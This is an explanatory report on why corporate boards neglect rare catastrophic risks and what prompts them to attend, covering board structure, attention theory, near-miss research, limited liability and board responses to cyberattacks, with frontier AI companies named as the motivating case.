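# What makes corporate boards attend to rare catastrophic technology risks

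## What does it mean for a board to attend to a risk?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise its managers. Part of the board's job is to see that the company copes with its risks. Some of these are disasters that probably won't happen this year, or during any current director's term, but would ruin the company or hurt many outsiders if they did. Directors have little time, so they tend to neglect such disasters. Researchers in cyber security, climate and product safety have therefore studied what prompts boards to consider them, and the usual candidates are accidents, rules, lawsuits, insurers and investors. Their findings matter for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other industries have often learned from their first disasters, but the first AI disaster may be too large to learn from, so the boards of these companies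 may need some other prompt.

### Boards, committees and the agenda

Much of the best data on boards is American. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) does a yearly survey of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US listed companies. It found that the average board had 10.7 directors, 9.2 of them independent, which roughly means that they don't work for the company or have other important ties to it. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the accounts and the largest decisions, and check how managers handle the rest.

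Lawyers distinguish overseeing a risk, which is the board's job, from managing it. According to the legal guide *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, directors cannot and should not take part in day-to-day risk management, but they should actively monitor the company's key risks. At an electricity company whose lines run through dry forest, for example, managers decide which lines to inspect this month and which trees to cut. Directors ask whether the inspections are keeping up with the plan, how anyone would know if they were not, and whether the plan is good enough.

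Boards do much of this work in committees of four or five directors, who look into a subject in more depth than the full board can. The New York Stock Exchange requires three: audit (the accounts and the auditors), compensation (executive pay) and nominating or governance (the choice of directors). The average S&P 500 board had 4.1 committees in 2025. Spencer Stuart found that 11% had one for risk, 15% had one for environment, health and safety, and 18% had one for science and technology. About 45% of utilities had an environment, health and safety committee, compared with 1% of information-technology companies, where risk committees were just as rare. Large US bank holding companies must have a risk committee. Tonello (2025) notes in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that elsewhere the audit committee typically oversees risk, so at most companies the same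 committee is responsible for both rare disasters and the accounts.

What the full board discusses depends a good deal on its chair, who normally draws up the agenda. If the chair is also the chief executive, the person the directors ought to be checking has the most influence over what they look at. In 2025 the chief executive was also the chair at 42% of S&P 500 companies and 34% of those in the Russell 3000, a broader index, according to Tonello (2026), in *CEO/Chair Leadership*. These boards typically name a lead independent director, who presides when the independent directors meet alone and has a say in the agenda. Among Russell 3000 companies that combined the two posts and gave a reason, 44% said in 2025 that the chief executive was best suited to set the agenda, down from 57% in 2020.

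Directors have to do all of this part-time. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 ten years earlier. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports from a National Association of Corporate Directors survey that independent directors' yearly commitment rose from under 250 hours to over 300 in a decade. One edition of Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* put public-company directors at 321 hours, and the 2024 edition put them at 242. That is six to eight working weeks, including preparation. The average independent director of an S&P 500 company sits on 2.1 public boards. *Boards Are Spending More Time On Risk*, in the magazine Corporate Board Member, describes a year-long study in which boards spent 36% of their meeting time on operating and financial performance and 25% on strategy. That would leave 39% for everything else, including pay, succession,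 compliance and risks of every sort.

### Rare catastrophic risks

A rare catastrophic risk is a possible event with a low yearly probability and losses large enough to ruin the company or harm many people outside it. In cyber security, an example is an intrusion that shuts down the one company through which most of a country's pharmacies bill insurers. In climate, an example is a fire that burns a town after a power company's line falls in a windstorm, following years of worsening drought. In product safety, an example is a control software fault that crashes a new airliner.

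Smaller versions of all three happen often, and managers have data on them, but directors seldom have experience of the large ones. The independent directors who left S&P 500 boards in 2025 had served 11.6 years on average. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 89% of directors who serve that long would not see it during their tenure.

### The attention-based view

The most useful account of what it means for decision-makers to attend to something comes from organisation theory. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argued that what a firm does follows from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. He built on Herbert Simon, who had written fifty years earlier that people can weigh only a few consequences and alternatives at once, and that organisations steer decisions by steering what people consider.

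Ocasio defines attention as noticing, encoding and interpreting something, and focusing time and effort on it. People attend both to *issues*, meaning the problems, opportunities and threats they recognise, and to *answers*, meaning the proposals, routines and programmes they could adopt. By this definition, directors who have heard of a threat but have no idea what they could do about it have attended to an issue but not to answers.

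Ocasio's principle of *focus of attention* is that people attend to a limited set of issues and answers at any one time, and that only these affect what they do. Concentrating on one thing makes it easier to perceive and act on, and makes other things harder to perceive. Routine tasks need less attention. For example, an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. But routines can also continue when nobody is paying attention to them, and an annual safety report that directors have approved in the same form for ten years may be an example.

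The principle of *situated attention* is that what people focus on depends more on their situation than on their character. Ocasio supports it with field experiments in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues studied littering. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter already lay on the ground. They also littered less after an accomplice of the experimenters dropped litter in an otherwise clean place, because seeing the norm broken reminded them of it. Ocasio is reasoning by analogy, but the principle implies that the same directors may notice a danger in one meeting and miss it in the next.

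*Structural distribution of attention* is the principle that bears most directly on boards. A firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which issues, answers and people come together in each channel (a meeting, a report or a budget procedure). Ocasio gives the example of a committee meeting. If the members meet in a factory, production problems will be more salient to them than if they meet at headquarters. The agenda and the length of the meeting determine which issues they consider and how much energy they have left for finding answers. At the electricity company, a backlog of line inspections might reach the directors as one row in a long table for the audit committee, or the same facts might reach a safety committee as the only item of the afternoon, with the chief engineer in the room.

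The theory competes with rational-choice theory, in which directors weigh each risk by its probability and cost. If directors behaved that way, a trigger that brought no new information would change nothing, and an accident at another company would matter only as far as it changed the odds. If Ocasio is right, moving an item up the agenda or giving it a committee can change what a company does even when nobody has learned anything new. His paper does not settle which theory is right. He presents his model as a set of concepts and mechanisms, not a full theory of firm behaviour, and leaves open how place, time and procedure combine. The model can help identify where to look for an effect, but not how large the effect should be.

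### What directors talk about

Outsiders rarely hear what directors say to one another. Tuggle, Sirmon and colleagues (2010), in *Commanding board of director attention*, analysed hundreds of transcripts of board meetings to gauge how much attention directors gave to monitoring management. That attention varied from meeting to meeting, whereas it would have stayed about the same if directors monitored out of a steady sense of duty.

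Tuggle and colleagues found that directors gave more attention to monitoring when the company's performance had dropped below its earlier level, and less when performance had risen above that level or when the chief executive chaired the board. They explained the pattern in performance with prospect theory, which holds that people judge results against a reference point, here the company's own past, and feel a shortfall more keenly than a gain of the same size. They drew on research into power to explain the finding on chairs, since a chief executive who runs the meeting is well placed to steer it towards other topics.

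The result on performance is a problem for oversight of rare disasters, because such a risk does not lower profits before it strikes, and skimping on precautions may even raise them for a while. The poor performance that would prompt directors to check is therefore missing, or profits look better than usual, in the years when checking would help.

The result on chairs needs more caution because companies do not choose their chairs at random. Tonello reports that combining the roles of chief executive and chair is most common among the largest companies. In the Russell 3000, chief executives who hold both roles average 9.9 years as chair, compared with 4.6 for independent chairs. A chief executive's long and successful tenure could both earn them the chair and make directors less attentive, in which case separating the roles would not by itself restore the directors' attention.

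Extensive discussion of risk can also do harm. In a later study, described in the Strategic Management Society's *Understanding How CEO Narcissism Can Shape Risk-Taking*, Tuggle and three other researchers used text analysis on transcripts from 88 public firms with 197 chief executives over 20 years. Narcissistic chief executives kept the board's discussion of risk-taking positive in tone, which let them put more resources into risky strategies. A count of the words directors used about risk would have ranked these boards among the attentive ones.

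### How researchers measure attention

Because transcripts of board meetings are so rare, most researchers use less direct evidence, and minutes are the closest substitute. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach) examines a year of minutes from each of nine companies in which the Israeli government held a controlling stake. Of the issues that came up, 67% were supervisory. Managers presented a single option in 99% of cases, and the board disagreed with the chief executive in 3.3%. But directors asked for more information on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, and in 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's line in a vote. Nine state-controlled companies are a narrow base for conclusions about Silicon Valley or Wall Street. Other researchers have since studied minutes from elsewhere, including those of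 community banks in *Inside the Boardroom* (Bennett, Puri and Soto, 2024).

Minutes are imperfect evidence of a board's attention because the people who write them anticipate lawsuits. Torres's *Process Is Your Friend*, a toolkit for company lawyers, recommends concise minutes, partly to limit what an opponent could obtain in a lawsuit. The law firm Kennedys, in *Board minutes under the microscope*, observes that courts do not expect a transcript and that good minutes help to defend directors later. A heated half-hour discussion may therefore be recorded in one line, and a perfunctory item may get a careful sentence because a judge might look for it.

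Counting meetings is a cruder way to measure a board's attention. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* reviews two studies of US companies that linked how often boards met to company performance. Neither study could show whether directors were monitoring more or only being brought up to date.

Committees and their charters (the documents that set out their duties) are public and easy to compare. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* assumes that a board's committees indicate its regular tasks, because committee structure is fairly stable. That stability makes the measure nearly useless for detecting a burst of concern that lasts six months after an accident. Charters also don't show how committees spend their time. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given oversight of AI to a specific committee, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).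 This establishes a channel in Ocasio's sense, but doesn't show what the committee discusses.

Directors' expertise is another popular proxy for attention. By Tonello's count, the share of S&P 500 directors with technology expertise rose from 20% to 44% between 2021 and 2025, and 27% now claim cyber security experience. But companies report these skills themselves, and over roughly the same period the share of S&P 500 boards that publish a table of directors' skills rose from 38% to 80%, so some of the increase must come from better record-keeping. Sikora, using the biographies of Russell 3000 directors, found that technology skills had grown by only a few percentage points in recent years. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) cites a survey in which 63% of directors, but only 43% of chief executives, thought their board had expertise matching the company's most pressing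 issues.

To measure board attention across thousands of companies, researchers usually count how often annual reports mention a risk such as cyber attacks. Managers and lawyers write those passages for investors and regulators, and they can double the length of one without any director spending more time on the risk.

*Attention to Attention*, a later paper by Ocasio, separates attention into the perspective people bring to a situation, their active engagement with it, and the resulting selection of issues. Skills and committees are, roughly, evidence of perspective, and minutes are evidence of selection. Only transcripts come close to showing engagement, which is probably what people mean when they wish a board had paid attention.

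### Discussion, decisions and harm

A trigger can affect whether directors discuss a risk, what they decide, and how much harm occurs, but studies of triggers often measure only one of these. For example, the electricity company's board may hear a briefing on wildfire, it may then pay to bury the riskiest lines or have managers cut the power on windy days, and fewer houses may burn. Each step can happen without the next. Harm can also fall without any action by the board, if a regulator orders the company to bury the lines.

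Discussion is the easiest of the three to obtain. In *Boards Have More Risk On The Agenda*, Corporate Board Member concludes from its survey that risk already takes up more of the agenda, but that it is still unclear whether directors decide anything differently. Nearly two-thirds of respondents called clear thresholds for rethinking strategy critical to an effective discussion of risk. In the magazine's earlier study, only 19% of boards used scenario planning beyond five years. When discussion changes nothing, directors may be engaged in symbolic oversight, going through accepted motions, or they may have examined the risk closely and found the existing plan sound. A researcher has to see what the directors asked for to tell which is true, so the requests and initiatives that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted are better evidence than the number of agenda items.

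Harm is the outcome that matters, but it is the hardest to observe. Suppose that 500 companies each have an independent 1% chance of disaster every year. We would expect five disasters a year, though the count would commonly vary by two in either direction by chance. If a new rule halved the risk, the expected number would fall to 2.5, and we could not distinguish the rule's effect from chance using a single year's count. We could with ten years of counts, provided that nothing else changed. Near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, are more frequent, so they reveal a change in risk sooner if companies record them honestly.

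## Why do boards tend to neglect rare catastrophes?

Wharton professors Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem asked directors and executives at large companies, most of them American, how they dealt with rare disasters. They described the answers in a radio interview, published by Insurance Thought Leadership as *Why Risk Management Is a Leadership Issue*. Kunreuther said that firms had put very little emphasis on low-probability events before the 11 September 2001 attacks. When Useem asked people in the boardroom whether directors had discussed cyber or catastrophic risk 15 years earlier, they typically said no. The interviewees said they had been alarmed by the 2001 attacks, a few hurricanes including Sandy, the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011.

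These are recollections, and people who have had a fright may remember having been more careless than they were. Useem and Kunreuther also didn't tell the interviewer how many people they had asked. But directors don't claim to have solved the problem since. In *The role of the board in preparing for extraordinary risk*, a McKinsey podcast from the Covid-19 pandemic, Celia Huber of the firm reported on its yearly survey of about 1,500 directors. Only 7% gave their board the top rating for risk management over the previous year, and 40% said their organisation was ready for the next large crisis.

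Boards may neglect rare catastrophes for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Better information may help if directors underestimate a danger, but not if they already understand it and neglect it because other people would bear most of the damage.

### Years without a disaster

People can learn the odds of an event by reading them or by experiencing the outcomes. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from a hidden set of odds, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money.

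One of the choices resembles the decision whether to pay for a precaution. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The certain loss is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Among students who had read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Over six such choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

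One of the two reasons Hertwig and colleagues found is that the students took small samples, with a median of 15 presses across both buttons. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and an event has a 10% chance on each draw, about 392 will see it once or never, 285 will see it the expected two times, and 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. When the rare event was the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen it too rarely took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

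The other reason is that students gave more weight to recent draws. The average payoffs from the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare event has usually not happened lately, so even a person with a long record tends to give it too little weight.

Directors have much smaller samples of catastrophe than the students had of their gambles. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening at a company each year, a director who spends a decade there has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the ten directors on a board each spent a decade at a different company, there is still a 37% chance that none of them has seen such a disaster. If they all spent the decade on the same board, the chance is 90%, because they share one sample. Recruiting directors from different companies therefore helps, but it leaves many boards with no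 first-hand knowledge of such disasters.

Experience can also lead directors to overestimate the risk. A director who lived through a disaster during those ten years might put the odds at one in ten, which is ten times too high. The average estimate across all directors could be correct, but most boards would still be too relaxed and a few too anxious, and the anxious boards might well be at companies that had already had a disaster.

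Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that it comes from sampling error, because the students hadn't seen the rare event often enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is only part of the cause. If sampling error is the whole explanation, a director who reads an accurate probability should give it proper weight, or even too much, as people tend to do when they choose from a written description. If people also discount odds that they know, directors will give a probability in the board papers less weight with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

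Neither side tested anything close to a board's situation. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary. The students in their study chose alone and for small sums, whereas directors deliberate as a group. With a new technology, it may be that nobody knows the true odds, so directors would have neither a reliable description of the risk nor enough experience of it.

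### Near misses

Near misses ought to make up for some of this missing experience. Suppose the electricity company's lines fall onto wet ground ten times before one falls onto dry grass. Each of those ten falls is evidence about the risk of fire, but directors who hear about them may take them as evidence that the system works.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

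Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer after a close call without necessarily believing that failure had become less probable. Surviving a close call is some evidence that a system can cope, so lowering the estimated risk a little can be rational, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not explain the response. If directors also feel safer after close calls, they could worry less about a risk even when its probability in a risk report has not changed.

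The effect of a near miss also depends on how people remember it. According to Dillon's *Close encounters*, people take more risks after "resilient" near misses, which they remember as a disaster avoided, and are more likely to take precautions after "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. Useem's example from Morgan Stanley fits the vulnerable kind. In 1993 a bomb went off in the basement of the World Trade Center, where the bank had offices. Its head of corporate security, Rick Rescorla, treated this as a near miss and insisted on a full evacuation drill every year. On 11 September 2001 he got almost all of the bank's nearly 4,000 people out of the South Tower, and died after going back to check.

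This suggests that what directors learn from an incident could depend on how the report is worded. The same event could be described as "the line fell and the safety systems worked" or "the line fell, and in last month's wind it would have burned the town". Dillon leaves open what happens in a group whose members have had different near misses, as board members often have.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a slower version of this process at NASA when she studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. She called it the normalisation of deviance. As NASA (2006) summarised her argument, overambitious goals and scarce resources turned the agency's technical culture into a "culture of production", with pressure for businesslike efficiency and deference to hierarchy. People gradually came to treat anomalies as normal. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster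 rockets on earlier flights, but each of those flights had returned safely.

Vaughan's explanation gives directors a larger role than the psychological one does, because a board approves the goals and budget that create the pressure but can't change how people perceive a close call. A later study of anomalies during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010, reported in Design World, gives this some support. It found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's significance.

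Airlines have probably done more than any other industry to learn from near misses, but their learning has a limit that matters for new technologies. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that were known to have caused accidents, but learned little from others. In 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach that had worked before.

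Even good data can be hard to interpret. Madsen and his colleagues cite a month of records from four airports that tracked aircraft on the ground. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but in about 483,000 interactions, two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times. Atlanta had 21 of these cases, and the researchers ask whether that shows danger or skill at keeping aircraft close together safely. A director who chose the reassuring explanation would not be obviously wrong. In an industry that has never had a catastrophe, every near miss falls outside the categories that airlines learned from.

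### Who bears the loss

Even directors who estimated every probability correctly might spend too little on preventing catastrophes, because shareholders have limited liability. If a company can't pay for all the damage it has done, its victims generally can't collect the rest from the shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of their shares. Lawyers call people or firms judgment-proof if they don't have enough assets to pay in full for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such parties have too little reason to take care or to insure against their liability.

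Consider a company worth $50 billion whose product has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution costing $2 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion, but shareholders would save only about $250 million in expected losses because they can lose no more than the company is worth.

| | Society as a whole | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
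| Loss if the disaster happens | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected saving from the precaution | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net result | gain of $3 billion | loss of $1.75 billion |

Shareholders lose money on the precaution even though it benefits society. They would break even only if they had $400 billion to lose, eight times what the company is worth. If victims had trouble proving who caused the damage, shareholders would expect to pay even less in compensation, so they would lose more by taking the precaution.

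This incentive can work even if directors aren't callous and never do this sum. Managers usually rank spending proposals by what they return to the company. That method leaves out the other $950 billion, and a safety proposal that looks poor on those terms may never reach the board.

Limited liability explains only part of the neglect, because it applies only to disasters that cost more than the company is worth. If a cyber attack would destroy the company but hurt hardly anyone else, shareholders would bear nearly the whole loss, so they should want the directors to prevent it whenever prevention is worth the money. When boards neglect that kind of danger too, there must be another cause.

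Directors also care about more than the share price. They have reputations to protect, and many would be horrified to preside over a disaster, whoever paid for it. This should make them more careful than the table suggests. But the career penalty is also capped, because a $50 billion disaster can already end a director's career and a $1 trillion one can do no more than that.

### What executives pass on

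Directors learn most of what they know about the company from its executives, so they may not hear about a danger even when nobody is hiding it. Huber described a company that realised, while reviewing a crisis, that it had "a bit of a hero culture". Nobody raised risks as they emerged, and the organisation rewarded people for diving in once a crisis had begun. An employee who prevents a crisis in such a company has no visible result to point to, and the board hears about a risk only once it has become a crisis.

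Executives can also affect how directors feel about the risks they do hear of. The most direct evidence is the transcripts that Tuggle and three other researchers studied, in which narcissistic chief executives kept talk of risk-taking positive. Dolan (2024) explains in *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* that the researchers scored narcissism by the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often press releases named the chief executive compared with other top executives, and the chief executive's pay relative to theirs.

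The link between narcissism and a positive tone was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board. According to the Strategic Management Society, a chief executive who chairs the board can choose who speaks, bring in outside experts who favour the idea, and hold the meeting somewhere pleasant. Chief executives may also influence who sits on the board. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which narcissistic chief executives tried to choose directors who resembled them in personality as well as background.

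The large photograph and high pay used to measure narcissism could also be signs of power or a good record. A successful founder might score highly, and the board might have sound reasons for optimism. Dolan also notes that the researchers could not fully capture the depth of the conversations. The risks they studied were investments the chief executive wanted to make, rather than dangers someone wanted to reduce. The study is good evidence that executives can make a gamble attractive to directors, but it doesn't show that executives keep warnings from directors.

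### Risk as opportunity

Non-executive directors know they depend on executives for information, and some work around it. Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024), in *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, interviewed 30 people at 29 British organisations, including banks, retailers, charities and housing providers. Most interviewees were serving or former directors, and together the 30 represented 62 organisations. Several spoke of "kicking the tyres", which meant visiting operations and talking to staff to check what executives told the board. One said directors very often lack the flow of information they need to ask good questions.

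All the interviewees thought that risk mattered in board discussions, and some called it central, but they often used the word for something other than danger. One said that deciding whether to open a new office was almost entirely about risk, meaning the chance of a poor return weighed against the chance of missing out on business. Another thought that taking no risk could be the biggest risk, because competitors would innovate and leave the organisation behind. A third wanted the risk register, the list of risks that managers keep for the board, to include things that could go right.

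A board can spend an afternoon on risk without mentioning a catastrophe. Directors are right to think about opportunities, since a company that takes no risks will earn nothing. But rare catastrophes are at a disadvantage in these discussions because an opportunity is usually specific and immediate, with an executive there to argue for it, while a catastrophe is hypothetical, and anyone who raises it is probably asking for money or a delay.

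Bryce and colleagues placed boards on a range between two approaches, "prescriptive" and "principled". Prescriptive boards follow documented procedures, separate executive and non-executive roles, and concentrate on threats. Principled boards rely more on judgement and informal conversation, see opportunities more readily, and are less likely to list risk as an agenda item. The same board can move along the range from one decision to the next.

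The interviews give reasons to doubt that prescriptive boards are better at noticing catastrophes. If the risk register came near the bottom of the agenda, directors often rushed through it. One interviewee spoke of blowing the dust off it every quarter, and another dismissed such requirements as "bloody hoops". Prescriptive boards also tended to concentrate on preventing compliance breaches, which would not bring up a disaster that no rule yet covers. At the other end of the range, a participant in one of the researchers' focus groups described boards of very large British companies that took their own success as proof that they managed risk well. These boards turned out not to have considered how their risks were linked.

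The researchers relied on directors' own accounts and asked about risk management in general rather than rare catastrophes. They did not compare how often each kind of board suffered a disaster. The interviews can explain how a board discussing risk might overlook a possible catastrophe, but not how often that happens.

### When neglect is reasonable

Neglecting some rare catastrophes may be sensible. Suppose a $50 billion company faces 100 unrelated dangers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying it in any year, and each would cost $100 million a year to remove. Removing one saves shareholders an expected $50 million a year, half of what it costs. Removing all 100 would cost $10 billion a year, a fifth of the company's value. Directors who meet seven times a year also could not study them all. Huber makes a similar point about earthquakes. If insurance is too expensive, a company might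 change its operations to withstand a magnitude 5.0 earthquake but not an 8.0.

But the 100 dangers together have about a 9.5% chance of destroying the company each year. A board that dismisses each of them separately, for good reasons, has accepted nearly a one-in-ten chance of ruin each year without discussing it. This favours measures that help against many dangers at once, such as spare cash or a practised crisis team. Nora Aufreiter, a company director who appeared on the podcast with Huber, calls this a baseline investment in general crisis preparedness. One finance director told Bryce and colleagues that something bad happens every 3 to 12 years, and ran the business to be ready for it.

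Directors can then choose a few dangers to examine closely. Huber worked with a board that began with 23 trends that created risk and picked out those that could change the future of the business. At its yearly strategy meeting, the board held a "premortem" on each of these, in which directors imagine that the event has happened and work out the consequences. Huber also says boards should treat existential risks as if they could happen, without adjusting for probability. A company can afford to do this for a shortlist, but doing it for all 100 dangers would bankrupt it.

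The argument that neglect is reasonable assumes that directors have weighed the danger, but often they have not. Kunreuther describes companies as having a threshold of concern, below which they give an event no further thought. He believes Volkswagen put the discovery of its emissions cheating below that threshold because it seemed improbable, though he and Useem relied on public information and interviewed nobody there. Whether an event falls below the threshold depends on the period directors have in mind. A danger with a 1% chance of striking each year is easy to dismiss, but it has about a 10% chance of striking within ten years and a 26% chance within thirty. Kunreuther therefore advises companies to think about the next ten years as well as the next one.

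What counts as unaffordable also depends on whose losses directors include. In the earlier example, the $2 billion precaution costs shareholders eight times what it saves them, so a board that thinks only of shareholders could examine it carefully and still turn it down. More information would not change that decision. Someone would have to make the company bear more of the loss or require it to take the precaution.

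## Do accidents change what boards attend to, and for how long?

The directors whom Useem and Kunreuther interviewed said that attacks, storms and a financial crisis had alarmed them into discussing dangers they used to ignore. An accident could do this by teaching directors something new about the odds or cost of a disaster, in which case they should change their precautions permanently. Or it could merely remind them of a danger they already knew about, in which case their concern would probably fade.

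*What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model of a well-informed company that has already chosen how much to spend on keeping hackers out. A successful attack costs the company money, but gives it no reason to change that spending unless it learns from the attack that the risk is worse than it thought. So if attacked companies with enough money change their policies, their boards have probably revised their view of the risk. The revision could be rational, or it could come from the shock of seeing something they had thought almost impossible.

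### After a company's own accident

Hackers stole personal information about almost 70 million customers from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Target announced $100 million of security measures. Its operating profit over the next four quarters was 28.6% lower than over the previous four. It later reported $292 million in expenses from the breach, including those for settling customers' lawsuits and dealing with state investigations.

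Kamiya and colleagues tested whether boards usually respond to such attacks, using data breaches that hackers caused at US public companies between 2005 and 2014. They compared the attacked companies with similar ones that had not reported an attack, before and after the event. They measured board attention by whether the board or one of its committees had an explicit duty to oversee risk across the whole firm. After an attack, companies became more likely than the comparison group to have such a duty, mainly because they gave it to a committee. The result held without financial companies, which suggests it was not simply due to the rule that large US banks must have a risk committee.

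Changes in the chief executive's pay are better evidence that directors reached a decision than a committee's duties are, because directors set that pay themselves. In the year of the attack and the two years after it, bonuses fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of the chief executive's pay. Total pay did not change significantly, but boards replaced some stock options with restricted stock, which an executive cannot sell for a time. Options fell by 6.6 percentage points as a share of pay, and restricted stock rose by 10.4. Options encourage risk-taking because they gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero when it drops, whereas restricted stock loses value along with the share price. The boards had therefore given their chief executives less reason to take risks. They were not significantly more likely to replace them.

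The pay results rest on only 88 yearly observations from attacked companies, matched with 88 from others. A larger problem is that the researchers concentrated on attacks in which hackers took financial information, such as card or social security numbers, because other attacks had little effect on the company. Those attacks cost shareholders an average of $607 million over three days. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, the published version of the study by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, reports that this loss was much larger than what the company itself had to pay out. The directors who created risk committees and cut bonuses had just watched the share price fall, and many would have been expecting lawsuits and investigators. As with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, blame, publicity and legal trouble came with the accident. Comparing attacked companies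 with others can show that the attack and its consequences together changed the board, but not what directors would have done if nobody outside had found out.

A more recent study, *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, examines whether attacked companies also change who sits on the board, and whether they suffer fewer attacks as a result. It covers 3,811 US public companies from 2010 to 2021, with 22,106 yearly observations and 428 attacks. The researchers classed directors as IT experts if they had a degree in a subject related to information technology. On average, these experts made up 0.1% of a board. Wider definitions give higher figures, though still low ones. For *Inexpert Supervision*, researchers read filings from 1,000 randomly chosen companies in the Russell 3000, and fewer than 15% of the companies disclosed a director with expertise in cyber security.

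When the share of IT experts on the board was one percentage point (one standard deviation) higher, companies reported 6% fewer phishing attacks (tricking employees into giving away information), 5.5% fewer misconfiguration attacks (exploiting wrong security settings) and 7.5% fewer cases of unauthorised access, relative to the average. Hackers also took fewer records. But these companies did not report fewer attacks in total, or fewer involving malicious software, the most common known type.

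Companies choose their directors, so those that appoint an IT expert may differ in other ways that affect security. The researchers tried to correct for this with an instrument, a factor that affects which companies appoint experts but should not otherwise affect attacks. US states adopted laws at different times that require companies to disclose data breaches. The instrument combines whether a company's home state had such a law with the number of IT experts already on boards in that state. They used it to estimate which companies would appoint experts, and correcting the main analysis for that choice barely changed the results.

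This works only if the laws affect attacks solely through the appointment of experts. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the same laws encourage managers to reduce their companies' exposure to cyber risk. If so, attacks could fall in a state with such a law even if nobody appointed an expert. The laws may also change which attacks become public. The researchers used the instrument only for the general link between experts and attacks, so it doesn't help show what boards do after an accident.

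On that question, *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* reports a feedback loop, in which attacked companies add IT experts and companies that add IT experts then have fewer attacks. Liu and Babar, in *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches*, had proposed such a loop after reviewing 203 studies. The estimates are statistically significant, but their size matters more here:

- One attack predicted a rise of about 0.001 in the study's measure of IT experts over the next two or three years.
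- A rise of 1 in that measure over three years predicted 0.012 fewer attacks in a year.
- Multiplied together, these give 0.000012 fewer attacks a year for each attack suffered. The average company had about 0.019 attacks a year, so the reduction is less than a tenth of 1%.

The paper describes the measure in some places as a number of directors and in others as a share of the board, but the multiplication gives the same result either way. Each earlier attack predicted 0.079 more attacks a year, more than 6,000 times the reduction from the new directors. The researchers attribute this increase to hackers returning to companies they have already breached. The second estimate in the list also comes from all companies in the sample, including those that had never reported an attack, so it doesn't show that experts appointed in response to an attack help.

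Technical knowledge among chief executives and directors may still be valuable. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, which covers Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, links fewer breaches at the larger companies to chief executives with IT experience and to boards with ties to technology firms. But attacks seem to bring very little of this knowledge onto boards.

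An accident may also direct attention too narrowly. *Driven to Distraction*, a paper in Organization Science, argues that people trying to learn from a failure look for a simple explanation and focus especially on human error, which leaves less attention for other causes. The paper hypothesizes that failures from human error then fall while failures from other causes rise. At the electricity company from the earlier sections, a fire that began when a worker skipped an inspection might lead to excellent training for inspectors while the old wires kept corroding. A board that counted only failures like the last one would think it had solved the problem.

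### Accidents at other companies

A company that would not survive a disaster can learn only from disasters at other companies. These peer events also help researchers separate a board's response to an accident from its response to being blamed for one. When hackers breach one retailer, nobody holds another retailer's directors responsible.

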